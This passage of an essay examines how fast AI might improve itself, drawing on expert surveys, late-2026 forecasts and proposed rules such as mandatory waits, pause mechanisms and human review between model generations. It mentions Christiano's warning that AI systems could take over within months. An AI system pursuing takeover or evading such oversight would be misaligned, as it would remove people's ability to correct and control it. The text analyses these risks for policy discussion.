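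Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced research skills for their own use. A company that released such a model would help its competitors, and serving customers would take chips that it could use for research. Other interviewees thought that companies couldn't keep their best models private because they have to show investors growing revenue. If companies do keep them private, outsiders may not notice an acceleration until it is well under way, leaving them less time to respond. This may be why almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, even though they were split on whether regulators should set fixed red lines.

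In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey that covered both speed and extinction. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences. One question presented the argument that AI that did nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Roughly half of those who answered gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly right. The median estimate was 5 percent for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

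The two results don't show whether the people who expected rapid progress were also the ones who feared extinction, which is what Cotra's diagnosis would predict. The survey is also three years old, from a time when AI agents could do very little research on their own, so a new one might produce quite different numbers.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's November report led several prominent forecasters to expect rapid progress sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project has dramatically shortened its timelines. The project distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, from an AI that could automate all white-collar work. Unlike the project, Mowshowitz puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it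 existed by the end of 2028.

Christiano went further in a series of talks and an interview with Patel. He thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, though he does not predict that they will. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This warning is more consistent with his older work than it may seem, because his "slow" takeoff never implied that people would have decades to prepare.

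Differences in speed can move such forecasts by years. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, this would take about 43 months. If the doubling time started at 3.6 months and shrank by 10 percent with each doubling, it would take about 17 months. Mowshowitz concludes from this kind of uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later.

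None of these forecasts covers an AI that spends years improving at one task. An AI that slowly gets better at finding flaws should worry these forecasters mainly because a fast, general system might soon do the same job much better.

### Proposals that depend on speed

In September 2026, a group of researchers and executives published a white paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. Its authors include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If it took four weeks, progress would be thirteen times as fast as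 normal, well above OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

The white paper describes such an explosion as far from certain, since a shortage of computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. It still recommends preparing in advance because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." It proposes giving governments ways to see how far companies have automated AI research and to slow or pause it, along with mandatory incident reports and independent evaluators.

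Setting up a way to pause is a sensible response to uncertainty about speed, because it takes time but doesn't commit anyone to using it. A government that starts drafting its first reporting rules after an intelligence explosion begins will probably finish too late. If no explosion comes, the preparation will mostly have meant some paperwork and less secrecy.

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI promises to find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Keeping people in the loop also limits its speed. If people took a month to review each new system before it could help build the next, there could be at most twelve rounds a year.

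In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested several rules for the leading developers, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. In Ord's terms, the wait would set a minimum generation time, allowing about six rounds of improvement a year at 60 days and four at 90.

Such a limit would do little to slow AI at its present pace. A doubling time of 3.6 months brings only about a tenfold gain each year, whereas if each round doubled a skill, four rounds would bring a 16-fold gain and six would bring a 64-fold gain. The wait would mainly keep the rounds from shrinking to weeks or days. Companies could still make each round's gain larger, or perhaps avoid the wait altogether by releasing a series of models that were each only slightly stronger.

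Whether 90 days is enough also depends on what people have to do in that time. HAWK's designers needed less time to confirm an attack and withdraw their scheme. Ninety days is far too short to replace the cryptography in millions of devices, but it could give evaluators time to test a model and software owners a chance to repair the worst flaws the model finds. If a system doubles its skill every five years, the wait would hardly matter to anyone, since its developer would give up a gain of only about 3.5 percent.

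David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. How far this is true would depend on the details of the law. Rich companies can more easily afford expensive risk assessments, but the wait would hurt the leading developers most, because their rivals could catch up during it. Sacks's objection also doesn't address whether rapid self-improvement is dangerous, and a rule can be needed even if it benefits the company that proposes it.

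### The case that slow diffusion makes such rules unnecessary

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more fundamental objection that the speed at which researchers improve AI matters much less than the speed at which people put it to use. Somebody has to turn a new method into a useful product, and companies then have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill people, so society should have time to adapt without drastic restrictions on developers.

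They expect a very slow takeoff by Cotra's measure, even if AI keeps doing better on tests. That weakens the case for a pause to guard against sudden economic or military upheaval. They also worry that limiting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather invest in resilience, which helps however fast AI advances.

The argument is strongest for uses that need many people's cooperation, such as running hospitals or replacing most of the workforce. It is much weaker inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research on the day they finish training it. OpenAI's agents already do much of its research work. A feedback loop could therefore speed up inside a few companies while AI is still spreading slowly elsewhere.

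Slow diffusion can also help attackers, who don't have to wait for it themselves, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. If a flaw-finding system becomes dangerous before the world's waterworks have adopted the repairs, people are exposed because diffusion is slow.
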